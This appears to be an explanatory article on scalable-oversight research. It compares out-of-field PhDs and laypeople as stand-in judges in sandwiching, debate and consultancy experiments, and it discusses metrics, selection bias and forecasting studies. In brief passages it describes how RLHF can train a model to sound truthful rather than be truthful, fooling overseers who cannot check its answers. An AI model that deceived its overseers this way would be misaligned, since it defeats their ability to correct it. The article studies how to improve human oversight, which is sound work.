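# PhDs from Other Fields or Laypeople: Who Should Stand In for the Weak Overseer in AI Oversight Experiments?

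## What is a stand-in overseer, and why does it matter who plays the part?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisors. Researchers study it with experiments in which people judge an AI's work in a field where they lack expertise, and they check those judgments against expert judgments or an answer key. The people judging are called stand-in overseers because, during the experiment, they play the role of someone supervising a system more capable than they are. Some researchers recruit laypeople, usually through crowdwork sites, where people can sign up for short paid tasks without advanced training. Others recruit out-of-field PhDs, who hold or are pursuing a doctorate in a subject other than the one they will judge. The group from which a study draws its stand-ins is its pool.

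### Supervising work one cannot check

Much of the worry comes from the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those scores, and the first model then learns to produce whatever the second one rates highly. If the raters consistently make the same mistake, both models learn it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. For example, a rater who knows no pharmacology will reward a confident wrong dose as readily as the right one.

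The difficulty also arises after training, whenever somebody has to decide whether to accept a model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) splits the risk of this decision into two rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The second rate depends on who is checking. The first may too, since people tend to choose checks they know how to do.

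*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives several reasons why a person might get it wrong. People have biases, lack knowledge of the field, and have limited ability to reason things through, especially in a short time. Some questions also require knowledge of more fields than any one person has mastered. An overseer may have any of these limitations without the others, which matters when a researcher decides whom to hire.

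If researchers test a remedy on questions that nobody can answer, nobody can mark the results. Irving and Askell therefore suggested starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. In one of their proposals, two experts in a field argue before a layperson. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They write that the cases that matter for oversight are those in which people must assess issues outside their expertise, so they recruited non-experts. The stand-in's ignorance is a small-scale version of the ignorance everyone may have when faced with a more advanced system.

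### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to set up such tests, called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a worked-out design with three parties. The non-expert participants understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge and cannot do it reliably alone. The model has most or all of the necessary ability, but nobody can count on it to use that ability as its overseers wish. The expert evaluators could supervise the model properly, so they stay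 out until the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did. During the trial the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. If they used a specialist's notes, a successful trial would be little evidence that the method works when no specialist knows the answer.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician could read, but also on outdated studies, debunked ones and a lot of uninformed writing from social media. The experiment tests whether a group of non-clinicians can get it to give only sound advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. They might ask the same question in many different ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians check the advice only after the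 group has adjusted its method and is satisfied with it. If the advice is bad, the researchers revise the strategy and repeat the cycle. They hope to find a method that works the first time, when no expert is available to catch the errors.

The term "non-clinician" covers both a biochemist and a bus driver. Cotra's other examples are similarly broad: people who cannot code overseeing a model that writes software, or people who know very little physics overseeing one that answers physics questions. She listed the selection of judges, their training and the amount of practice they get among the practical details likely to affect how well these methods work. She also defined a model's superiority relative to a particular group, such as workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork site. A model may outperform the bus driver on medical questions but not the biochemist. If so, an experiment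 with the biochemist as overseer has no gap in ability for an oversight method to make up.

Most experiments simplify the design, often by using multiple-choice questions with a known answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did, so that no expert has to take part. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) kept the answer key and also replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster. This makes it easy to try many methods, but it can't show which people to recruit.

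### The protocols and how researchers score them

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for helping a judge evaluate a stronger system's answer. Three protocols recur in this literature.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. The debaters usually run on the same underlying model, so that neither is more skilled. Over several rounds, each attacks the weak points in the other's case, and the judge reads the transcript. The hope is that a debater who makes a false claim will lose to an opponent who exposes it. According to Michael and colleagues, debate favours the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. The refutation must also convince the judge, which it cannot do if the judge is unable to follow it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate might work only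 with judges above some threshold of ability.

In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for an answer that the experimenters assign, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant before deciding. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a comparison for debate and as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one unreliable expert, one person who cannot verify the expert's claims, and no opponent. Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, place consultancy among the set-ups that can induce automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

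Open consultancy is the same arrangement except that the AI argues for the answer it prefers. This is closer to ordinary chatbot use, where the AI presents the answer it has chosen. It also greatly changes what a judge's score means. Consider a judge who practises pure deference, accepting the AI's answer without evaluating its reasons. On questions with two options, that judge will be right half the time in consultancy, because the experimenters assign the AI the correct answer half the time. In open consultancy, the same judge will be right as often as the AI is. If the AI answers 90% of the questions correctly, a judge can score 90% without reading any of its arguments. Kenton and colleagues included open consultancy to learn whether a weak judge would catch the errors an AI makes when it chooses its own answer or would simply pass them on.

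A judge's unassisted accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right without the AI or the protocol, and assisted accuracy is the share the judge gets right with it. Some studies measure the two in separate conditions. Carro and colleagues instead asked each participant for a verdict before and after the debate, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Both designs need the unassisted figure, because a judge who does well after a debate may have known the answer beforehand. Researchers also need to compare it with chance, which is 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four.

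A raw gain in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much room there was to improve. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper about weak models supervising stronger ones, introduced a measure that takes the room into account, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, applied it to judges. Its full name is "performance gap recovered", or gap recovered for short:

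gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − unassisted accuracy)

Suppose a group of laypeople answers 50% of a set of questions correctly alone and 70% after reading debates, and experts answer 90% correctly. The debates added 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the gap recovered is 50%. If the debates had misled the group and lowered its accuracy to 40%, the gap recovered would be −25%. Two of the three scores in this calculation come from whichever people the researchers recruited as stand-ins.

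### What a stand-in may lack

Researchers can produce a non-expert in two ways. One is to withhold something the judge needs. Michael et al. and Khan et al. ask questions about a story that the debaters can read, while the judge sees only the passages the debaters choose to quote. Under that rule, a professor of literature lacks the story just as any other judge would. A time limit has a similar effect. The other way is to recruit people who never had the expertise, which gives the researcher much less control over what is missing.

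Kenton and colleagues think hiding a text imitates the real problem too narrowly. They expect advanced AI to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they want the gap in experiments to come from several such capabilities at once. Khan and colleagues, who used a hidden text, acknowledge that better access to information is only one way a future model may be stronger than its supervisors. This is a good argument for recruiting people with real gaps in their abilities, but it also makes it more important to know which gaps they have.

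An overseer may lack at least six things: facts of the field, knowledge of nearby fields, general reasoning skill, research skill, time and motivation. An invented example shows how an overseer can lack some of these but not others. A drug doubles the amount of a certain protein in a dish of cells but doesn't change the amount of the protein's messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene from which a cell builds the protein. The question is whether the drug switched on the gene or slowed the protein's breakdown. An AI argues fluently that the drug switched on the gene, because active genes yield more protein and there is more protein. The argument is wrong, because a more active gene should have produced more messenger RNA as well.

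An organic chemist with a doctorate and a crowdworker with no scientific training judge this answer as stand-in overseers. Both would count as non-experts in a study of biology questions. The entries below are plausible guesses about them.

| What may be missing | Its use on this question | The chemist | The crowdworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the field | Knowing that a more active gene makes more messenger RNA | Half remembers it from a course | Has probably never needed it |
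| Knowledge of nearby fields | Seeing that an amount can rise because removal has slowed | Knows it well from reaction rates | May reach it by analogy, such as a bath with a slow drain |
| General reasoning skill | Noticing that one measurement did not move, and asking why | Probably strong | Could be anything from weak to excellent |
| Research skill | Finding a source that settles the point, and reading it correctly | Has years of practice | Can search the web, but rarely reads scientific papers |
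| Time | Working through the argument before deciding | Depends on the study | Depends on the study, and pay by the task rewards speed |
| Motivation | Caring whether the verdict is right | Pay, curiosity and some professional pride | Mostly pay, unless the study adds a bonus for accuracy |

The chemist has a real chance of rejecting the AI's answer even with almost no knowledge of biology. In a steady state, the amount of a substance equals its rate of production divided by the rate constant of its breakdown, so halving that constant doubles the amount even if production stays the same. Any chemist has seen this relation many times. The crowdworker might also reject the answer by persistently asking what the messenger RNA has to do with it, but starts with less relevant knowledge.

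Suppose the chemist catches the error and the crowdworker does not. The difference could come from the half-remembered course, knowledge of reaction rates, sharper reasoning, a better search, or ten more minutes and a higher fee. Time and motivation depend on the study's terms of hire rather than on traits of the two people. A researcher could offer both the same terms, though pay and working conditions often differ between the two pools in practice. The crowdworker also does not represent all laypeople, since a pool that requires no training can still include people who have it, such as a retired biologist.

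"Non-expert" means only that someone does worse than the experts on a task, whatever the reason. Whether the reason matters depends partly on whether skill at judging arguments carries over to new fields. Irving and Askell raised the point that this skill is different from knowledge and might carry over even where expertise does not. If it does, a chemist judging biology questions has an ability that many laypeople may lack, and a protocol that works for chemists could fail for crowdworkers. If it does not, PhDs from other fields may cost more to hire than laypeople and have the same limitations as overseers.

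Should PhDs from other fields or laypeople play the overseer in these experiments? When an oversight protocol succeeds or fails with one of these groups, how much of the result is due to the protocol, and how much to the people judging?

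## Is a non-expert defined by a credential or by a measured score?

Researchers have to decide who counts as a non-expert before they can separate the effect of a protocol from the effect of the people using it. They can go by what someone has studied, what someone claims to know, or how someone scores on a test. The choice mattered in the first sandwiching experiment, in 2022, when the researchers removed two people for scoring too well.

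### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues hired ten contractors through Surge AI, a company that supplies people to label data, and left the vetting and training to the company. Five of the contractors lacked knowledge of the subjects they were asked about. Their questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other five answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words, and were limited by time because they had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

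The model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic had trained it with RLHF to be a helpful chat assistant. It was far weaker than the models of 2026, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest. Participants could question it however they liked and restart the conversation if they suspected it had told them something false. After each answer they saw the correct one, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone. Any skill they picked up during the first set would have raised their score alone and made the model's help look less useful than it was.

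| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Participants alone, pooled answers | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model after five solved examples | 61.9 | not run |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, pooled answers | 78.0 | 86.0 |
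| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The pooled rows combine several people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones. The expert score for MMLU is a guess by the question set's creators at what a committee of specialists would achieve.

With the model's help, the average participant gained 18.2 points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY, and outperformed the model alone. Participants found it useful to ask the model for individual facts before asking about the whole question, and to ask whether each answer option was true or false separately. However, a reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests that part of the MMLU gain came from knowledge the participants already had.

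On MMLU, the model was barely better than the participants it was supposed to outperform. When the researchers simply asked it the questions, it scored 57.2%, the same as the participants' average. Its best result was 65.6%, slightly below the 66.0% that the participants' pooled answers reached without its help.

### The two excluded participants

The human scores in the table come from eight of the ten participants. In each group of five, one person had scored far higher than the rest without the model, with 84% against an average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both also beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching assumes that the model can supply something participants lack, which was probably not true of these two. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the pair, they thought one was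 unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

No degree certifies either talent, so a rule against hiring people with degrees in the tested subjects could easily have let both of them in.

Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions created "a real but unavoidable selection effect". Removing people who do well alone makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless to someone. As a rough estimate from the published numbers, restoring the excluded MMLU participant raises average unassisted accuracy to (4 × 57.2 + 84) ÷ 5, or about 62.6%, which is higher than the model's score even when it is given five solved examples.

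The effect on the gain depends on how the excluded people would have done with help. Suppose help made no difference to them, so that one stayed at 84% and the other at 89%:

| | MMLU, four people | MMLU, all five | QuALITY, four people | QuALITY, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 57.2% | 62.6% | 48.6% | 56.7% |
| Assisted accuracy | 75.4% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| Gain in points | 18.2 | 14.6 | 28.2 | 22.6 |
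| Gap recovered | 55% | 53% | 63% | 61% |

The average gain falls by a fifth because one person in five now contributes nothing to it. Gap recovered hardly changes because that person also adds little to the gap. A person who scores 84% on MMLU is only 6 points below the experts, while the other four are 32.8 points below on average. Including the fifth person leaves the total gain at 72.8 points and raises the total distance from the experts only from 131.2 points to 137.2.

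Other assumptions give a wider range. If the model's help had lifted the trivia expert to 90%, gap recovered on MMLU would be 57%. If that person had trusted the model too much and dropped to the others' assisted average of 75.4%, it would be 47%. The assumed expert score affects the result even more. With the four original participants, an expert score of 85% instead of 90% would raise gap recovered to 65%, and a score of 95% would lower it to 48%.

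### Degrees, claims and tests

In effect, the exclusions defined a non-expert as someone who scores low without help. But most researchers have to choose participants before they have any scores, so they rely on information that is easier to collect.

Some studies define non-experts by education. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets unusually precise limits. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they looked for people who knew some science but not much. For chemistry, participants needed at least one college-level course in the subject or a related one. They could be partway through a chemistry degree, but they could not have completed one or have equivalent experience from work or a hobby.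 For biology, a course in genetics met the minimum, but a course in nutrition did not.

These limits concern only the subject in question. An economist with a doctorate and one college chemistry course would qualify, and so would a shop assistant who had taken the same course. Such a rule excludes experts but doesn't separate out-of-field PhDs from laypeople, so the resulting group can include many people with advanced degrees. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 107 of the 116 people reported their education, and 48 of those had a postgraduate degree, including six with doctorates. Sixteen people had professional experience in medicine and ten in law, and the experiment covered both fields.

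A doctorate is also a poor guide to expertise unless the field matches. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the results of scientific experiments, recruited a comparison group of experts, 74.4% of whom had doctorates. It still matched each expert's specialism to the questions, because a mismatch would have lowered the expert score.

Asking people to rate their own knowledge is easier, but who counts as a novice depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. In *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of digital shopping advisers, participants rated their knowledge from 1 to 7. The researchers counted ratings up to 4 as novice and the rest as expert. In an earlier sample of 135 people, 66 were novices by that cutoff. Only 34 would have been novices if a rating of 4 had counted as expert.

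*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared people who claimed expertise with people who did not. Each participant read 48 Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it referred to a group, one specific person, or anyone who fitted a description. Guessing would have got a third of them right. Hartmann recruited 66 native English speakers through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and 41 of them had listed "English language" among their skills. Hartmann also recruited seven local students who spoke English as a second language and had strong results in linguistics classes.

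The crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English scored 68.5%, those who did not scored 69.0%, and the students scored 80.8%. Claiming expertise therefore did not predict accuracy, partly because Hartmann took "English language" to mean linguistics and many native speakers probably did not. The students' higher score suggests that results in relevant classes predict accuracy better, but the evidence is weak. With only seven students, the difference between them and the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them with this pronoun.

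People also have a financial reason to claim whatever gets them into a study. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (Reid, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) tested 206 people who said they programmed in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript code. Only 55 (27%) answered all the programming questions correctly. *Do you really code?* (Danilova and Naiakshina, 2021) ran a similar check on the crowdwork site Clickworker, where 42% of those claiming programming skill failed.

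When researchers recruit non-experts, applicants have an incentive to hide what they know. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching non-experts how language models work inside, paid $12 to people who completed its study and $0.14 to those who failed the screening. Four people submitted the screening questionnaire repeatedly, changing their stated background in AI until they got in. The researchers noticed because they had several versions of these people's answers. They would not have detected anyone who hid the same background on the first attempt.

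With a knowledge test, researchers don't have to rely on what people say about their own expertise. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how overly agreeable chatbots mislead beginners, 24 undergraduates took a five-question quiz on machine learning. The quiz measured their accuracy and how well their confidence matched it. The researchers concluded that most were non-experts, although 21 of the 24 had taken or were taking a course in the subject. Scores on such a short quiz depend a lot on luck, though. Someone who gets half of such questions right in the long run has about a 19% chance of getting at most one of the five right.

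Tests have also become easier to cheat on. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) points out that people who cannot program can now answer typical screening questions with a chatbot. When a test is used to select non-experts, anyone can qualify by answering wrongly on purpose. Researchers can make this less likely by paying for correct answers and not revealing that the study accepts low scorers.

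### People who score low by chance

Even with a well-designed test, researchers can underestimate what low scorers know if they use the same scores both to select them and to measure their knowledge. A test score depends partly on ability and partly on luck. Luck roughly averages out across everyone who takes the test, but the lowest scorers tend to have had bad luck, which is partly why they scored so low. On a second test their luck will be about average, so their scores will tend to rise even if they have learned nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

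Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes how regression to the mean has misled psychologists who study unconscious perception. They selected participants who scored no better than chance on a test of awareness, found that these people still did well on another task, and concluded that they were using unconscious knowledge. Shanks simulated 200 people whose results on both measures came from the same underlying knowledge plus random error, so none of them had separate unconscious knowledge. The seemingly unaware people still averaged 64 on the second task, where zero meant no effect and the whole group averaged 101. Most of them were more aware than their test scores suggested.

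The size of the effect depends on r, the correlation between the two scores. If both tests have the same average and the same spread, then:

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

Suppose a pool averages 60% on a type of question, and people's true accuracy typically differs from that average by about 10 points. On a 25-question test, luck adds about as much variation, so the test's reliability, r, is roughly 0.5. A researcher selects low scorers who averaged 45%. On new questions, with no help, this group should average 60 + 0.5 × (45 − 60), or 52.5%. If the researcher treats 45% as the group's unassisted accuracy and then tests a useless protocol on new questions, the protocol will seem to add 7.5 points. With a 100-question test, r rises to about 0.8 and the false gain shrinks to 3 points.

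A separate pretest prevents this error. The researcher uses it only to choose people, then measures their unassisted and assisted accuracy on questions that weren't in the pretest. The chosen people will still know more than their pretest scores suggest, but their new unassisted scores will reflect this. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients enter a trial during a flare-up of pain, and *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests measuring symptoms several times before treatment.

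Bowman and colleagues used the same unassisted answers to exclude participants and to calculate the baseline. Luck had little to do with the exclusions, however. Someone whose true accuracy is 57% will usually score within 10 points of that on 100 questions, and the excluded MMLU participant scored 27 points above it.

Luck is a bigger concern in the pronoun study, where the selection favoured high scorers. To approximate the assistants a researcher might hire, Hartmann removed people who did worse than chance on the comments that required looking up the surrounding discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people averaged 78.5%. But that average includes the judgments used to select them, and luck typically moves a score on 48 items by 6 or 7 points, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new comments.

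Matching out-of-field PhDs with laypeople on a pretest can also make for a misleading comparison, because of regression to the mean. Suppose the PhDs average 60% and the laypeople 40%, and a researcher picks people from each pool who scored 50%. If r is 0.5 within each pool, the selected PhDs will average 55% on new questions and the selected laypeople 45%, because each group moves back towards its own pool's average. The groups therefore differ by 10 points before anyone receives help. Without a second unassisted test, the researcher could mistake that difference for evidence that the PhDs are better at judging an AI's arguments.

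### Guidance on choosing and describing people

Much of the recent guidance on human baselines, the human scores against which developers compare an AI, also applies to stand-in overseers, though it was not written specifically for them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, using the same instructions and tools as the AI. This suits the proposal's aim of placing an AI within the range of human ability. In an oversight experiment, such a sample would give a fair picture of laypeople, but it would contain few PhDs of any kind and might include some experts in the field under test.

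*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reports on AI models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It deals more with what to disclose about participants than with whom to choose. At a minimum, a report must state how many people formed the human baseline and what qualifications they had, which for experts means their field and their education or relevant work experience. For full credit, it must also explain how the researchers recruited them, any likely bias in the recruitment, and the statistical uncertainty in their scores. McCaslin and colleagues ask for these details because "expert" can mean many things and small samples give unreliable averages. Both problems also apply to oversight studies, since "non-expert" is at least as vague and their samples are often small.

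To compare out-of-field PhDs with laypeople, researchers need to report both participants' credentials and their unassisted scores on new questions. Bowman and colleagues reported scores but not participants' degrees or occupations, so readers can't tell whether the trivia expert was a layperson or had a PhD in another field. They did publish the scores of the two people they excluded, so readers can add those scores back into the averages.

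## How well do PhDs judge outside their own field?

The closest evidence comes from studies of political forecasting, economics experiments and medicine. In the forecasting studies, highly trained people did about as well outside their specialty as inside it. But doctors who weren't radiologists did clearly worse than radiologists at reading X-rays, and they accepted more wrong advice. Forecasting depends mostly on general reasoning habits, while reading X-rays takes specialist knowledge and practice with images, and someone overseeing an AI may need either.

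### Political forecasts

For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Most had a doctorate, and on average they had worked in their field for 12 years. Tetlock also had them forecast events outside their specialty, and he called them dilettantes when they did so. For comparison, he briefed some Berkeley undergraduates and gave them questions too.

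A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The forecaster divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. The economist Jason Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock then scored people in two ways. Calibration measures whether the things a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the forecaster gives high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance is perfectly calibrated, because one outcome in three occurs, but does not discriminate at all.

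The experts barely beat that strategy, and they did no better in their own field than outside it. The undergraduates did far worse than the experts in either case. This is the most favourable existing result for using out-of-field PhDs as stand-in overseers. Comparing experts with experts also avoids a common problem, because both groups have similar general ability and education.

The gap between the dilettantes and the students is harder to interpret. The dilettantes were older, had years of professional practice and probably followed the news more closely, so their doctorates may not explain the gap. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Tetlock in 1988 that the average expert in the project would struggle to outperform an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. If that is right, a well-informed layperson would do as well as a PhD. But the dilettantes were professionals working outside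 their area, and a sample of newspaper readers might have done worse.

Tetlock's choice of questions probably also hid some of what specialists know. On the economics site Econlib (2005), Bryan Caplan pointed out that Tetlock left out questions experts would find "dumb" because their field has reached a solid consensus on them. Specialists should have their largest advantage on those questions. An expert on a country can add little about who will win an election there in ten years, because nobody can predict that with confidence, but any pharmacologist can say whether a dose is dangerous. An AI may make mistakes on either kind of question. Tetlock's result suggests that out-of-field PhDs can weigh uncertain evidence about as well as specialists, but not that they can catch a false statement of settled fact.

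The experts also had little reason to do their best. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no public winners or losers, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. Many probably answered without much thought, making little use of whatever specialist models they had.

Good forecasters did differ from bad ones in how they thought. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. According to a chapter summary by the investment-research site CXO Advisory, this held for both specialists and dilettantes.

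### Questions chosen because PhDs fail them

The choice of questions causes a more serious problem with GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that developers often use to test AI models. GPQA used out-of-field PhDs as its non-experts and filtered the set to keep questions that such people tend to fail, so their scores underestimate how well PhDs do outside their field.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose three out-of-field PhDs each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and a researcher keeps only the questions that at least two of them got wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 1/8, and the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3/8, so the researcher keeps half the questions. On those questions, the share of correct answers is

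(1/8 × 0 + 3/8 × 1/3) ÷ 1/2 = 25%

The three people seem half as good as they are. This is regression to the mean again, with questions selected instead of people. If they tried the questions again with no memory of the first attempt, they would get 50% right. Real questions also differ in difficulty, so new PhDs would probably do worse on a filtered set than on an unfiltered one. Both scores are biased estimates of how they would do on ordinary questions from the field.

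Testing new PhDs and new laypeople on the same filtered questions would not fully solve the problem. The filter removes questions that PhDs can answer, including those that laypeople can't, so comparing the two groups on the remaining questions would tend to understate the PhDs' advantage.

### Forecasts of an economics experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) compared five groups, from professors to crowdworkers, on one forecasting task. They first ran an experiment in which 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair. The experiment had 18 versions with different incentives, such as a bonus, a donation to the Red Cross or a promise to show workers how they ranked. The five groups saw the average scores from three versions: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent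 per 100 points, and 2,175 with a bonus of 10 cents. They then predicted the average score in each of the other 15.

DellaVigna and Pope measured accuracy mainly by average error in points and by rank correlation, which is 1 if a forecaster puts the versions in exactly the right order and averages 0 for random guessing. In the table, a pooled forecast is the average of all the predictions in a group.

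| Forecasters | Number | Average error of individuals | Average rank correlation of individuals | Error of pooled forecast | Rank correlation of pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 208 | 169 | 0.41 | 93 | 0.83 |
| Economics PhD students | 147 | 168 | 0.48 | 92 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 0.45 | 88 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 0.37 | 101 | 0.71 |
| Crowdworkers | 762 | 272 | 0.42 | 147 | 0.95 |

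Individual crowdworkers had a much higher average error than the academics but did equally well on rank correlation. The crowdworkers' pooled forecast had the highest rank correlation of all.

The two measures give different results because a forecast can rank the scores correctly even when its predictions are all too high or too low. Suppose the true scores in three versions are 1,600, 1,900 and 2,100. A forecaster who predicts 1,300, 1,600 and 1,800 is 300 points too low each time but gets the order right. Another who predicts 1,750, 1,700 and 2,050 is off by only 133 points on average but puts the first two versions in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

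Many crowdworkers resembled the first forecaster. A quarter of the crowdworkers predicted scores that were on average at least 200 points too low, which almost none of the academics did. DellaVigna and Pope suspect this was partly because forecasters entered each prediction with a slider, which may have drawn them towards low values. The three scores on the screen should have prevented such large errors. Picking random numbers between 1,500 and 2,200, roughly the range of those scores, would have given an average error of 224 points, compared with the crowdworkers' 272. But the crowdworkers had a fair idea of which incentives work best, which nobody could have learned from random numbers.

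This may matter for the choice of oversight protocol. If the pattern carries over, laypeople would trail PhDs by less when judging a debate, where they only have to decide which of two answers is better, than when rating how good a single answer is. But the analogy is imperfect, because the forecasters didn't read any arguments and nobody was trying to mislead them.

All the PhD students were studying economics, so their results don't show how well PhDs judge outside their own field. The comparisons among the academics are more relevant. Psychologists, economic theorists and applied economists predicted the results about as well as behavioural economists, whose subject was closest to the experiment. Having written a paper on the topic of a particular incentive didn't help either. Its estimated effect was to increase the error by 7 points, and the data rule out a reduction of more than 9 points.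 Professors with more citations were no more accurate than those with fewer.

However, those academics were still close to their own specialty. Economists and psychologists both study incentives and run experiments, so they share many facts as well as methods. The study included no PhDs from more distant fields, such as history or chemistry, so we can't tell whether they would have done as well as the psychologists or as badly as the crowdworkers.

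The pools also differed in effort. Academics spent an average of 21 minutes on the survey, and 44% of them clicked a link to try the key-pressing task, which none of the crowdworkers did. The average error was 89 points larger than the academics' for crowdworkers with a college degree and 117 points larger for those without one. After adjusting for time spent and links clicked, the differences fell to 75 and 106, so effort accounts for some, but not most, of the gap. Offering another group of crowdworkers higher pay for accuracy, up to $5 per person, did not improve their forecasts.

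### Choosing people by a trial question

Accuracy varied widely within each pool. DellaVigna and Pope fitted a model that divides forecasters into an accurate type and an inaccurate type, whose predictions are much too low and vary more. The model put 89% of the academics in the accurate type, compared with 84% of the PhD students, 76% of the undergraduates, 72% of the MBA students and 32% of the crowdworkers. By this estimate, a researcher who recruits crowdworkers gets mostly poor judges, but a substantial minority of good ones.

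One question helped a lot in identifying accurate forecasters. It asked for the average score in the version, one of 15, that paid workers 4 cents per 100 points. Anyone can estimate this from the two scores on the screen, since it should lie between the 2,029 points for 1 cent and the 2,175 for 10 cents. The true average was 2,132. Crowdworkers whose prediction for this version was 100 points closer to the truth had errors about 31 points smaller on the other versions. The difference was 24 points for students and 10 for academics.

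DellaVigna and Pope combined this question with other information, such as time spent and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the crowdworkers. Individually, these people were nearly as accurate as the academics. When the researchers averaged forecasts in groups of 20, the chosen crowdworkers had an error of 81 points, against 101 for the academics. The researchers avoided counting lucky answers twice by testing their selection rule on people whose answers they hadn't used to build it, and by leaving the 4-cent version out of the final scores.

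A trial question was therefore more informative than rank, citations or field. This gives oversight researchers a reason to screen PhDs and laypeople with the same test instead of assuming that a doctorate identifies good judges. That test would have to measure something different from the trial question, such as whether a person notices a flaw in an argument.

Tetlock and colleagues also chose people by their results, in a political forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Each year they put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These forecasters did equally well the following year, although some experts had warned that their luck would run out. Being in a strong team may have helped them, so selection may not fully explain their results.

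Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016), a blog post about DellaVigna and Pope's results, proposes that a separate skill of clear thinking explains who predicted well. Scientific training and high intelligence would make this skill more likely without guaranteeing it, and the particular field wouldn't matter. The post estimates that the MBA students had the highest average IQ of any group, yet they did worse than the undergraduates. The clear-thinking explanation fits the finding that people who predicted one version well tended to predict others well. But DellaVigna and Pope didn't measure reasoning skill, so it remains a guess.

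### Doctors reading X-rays

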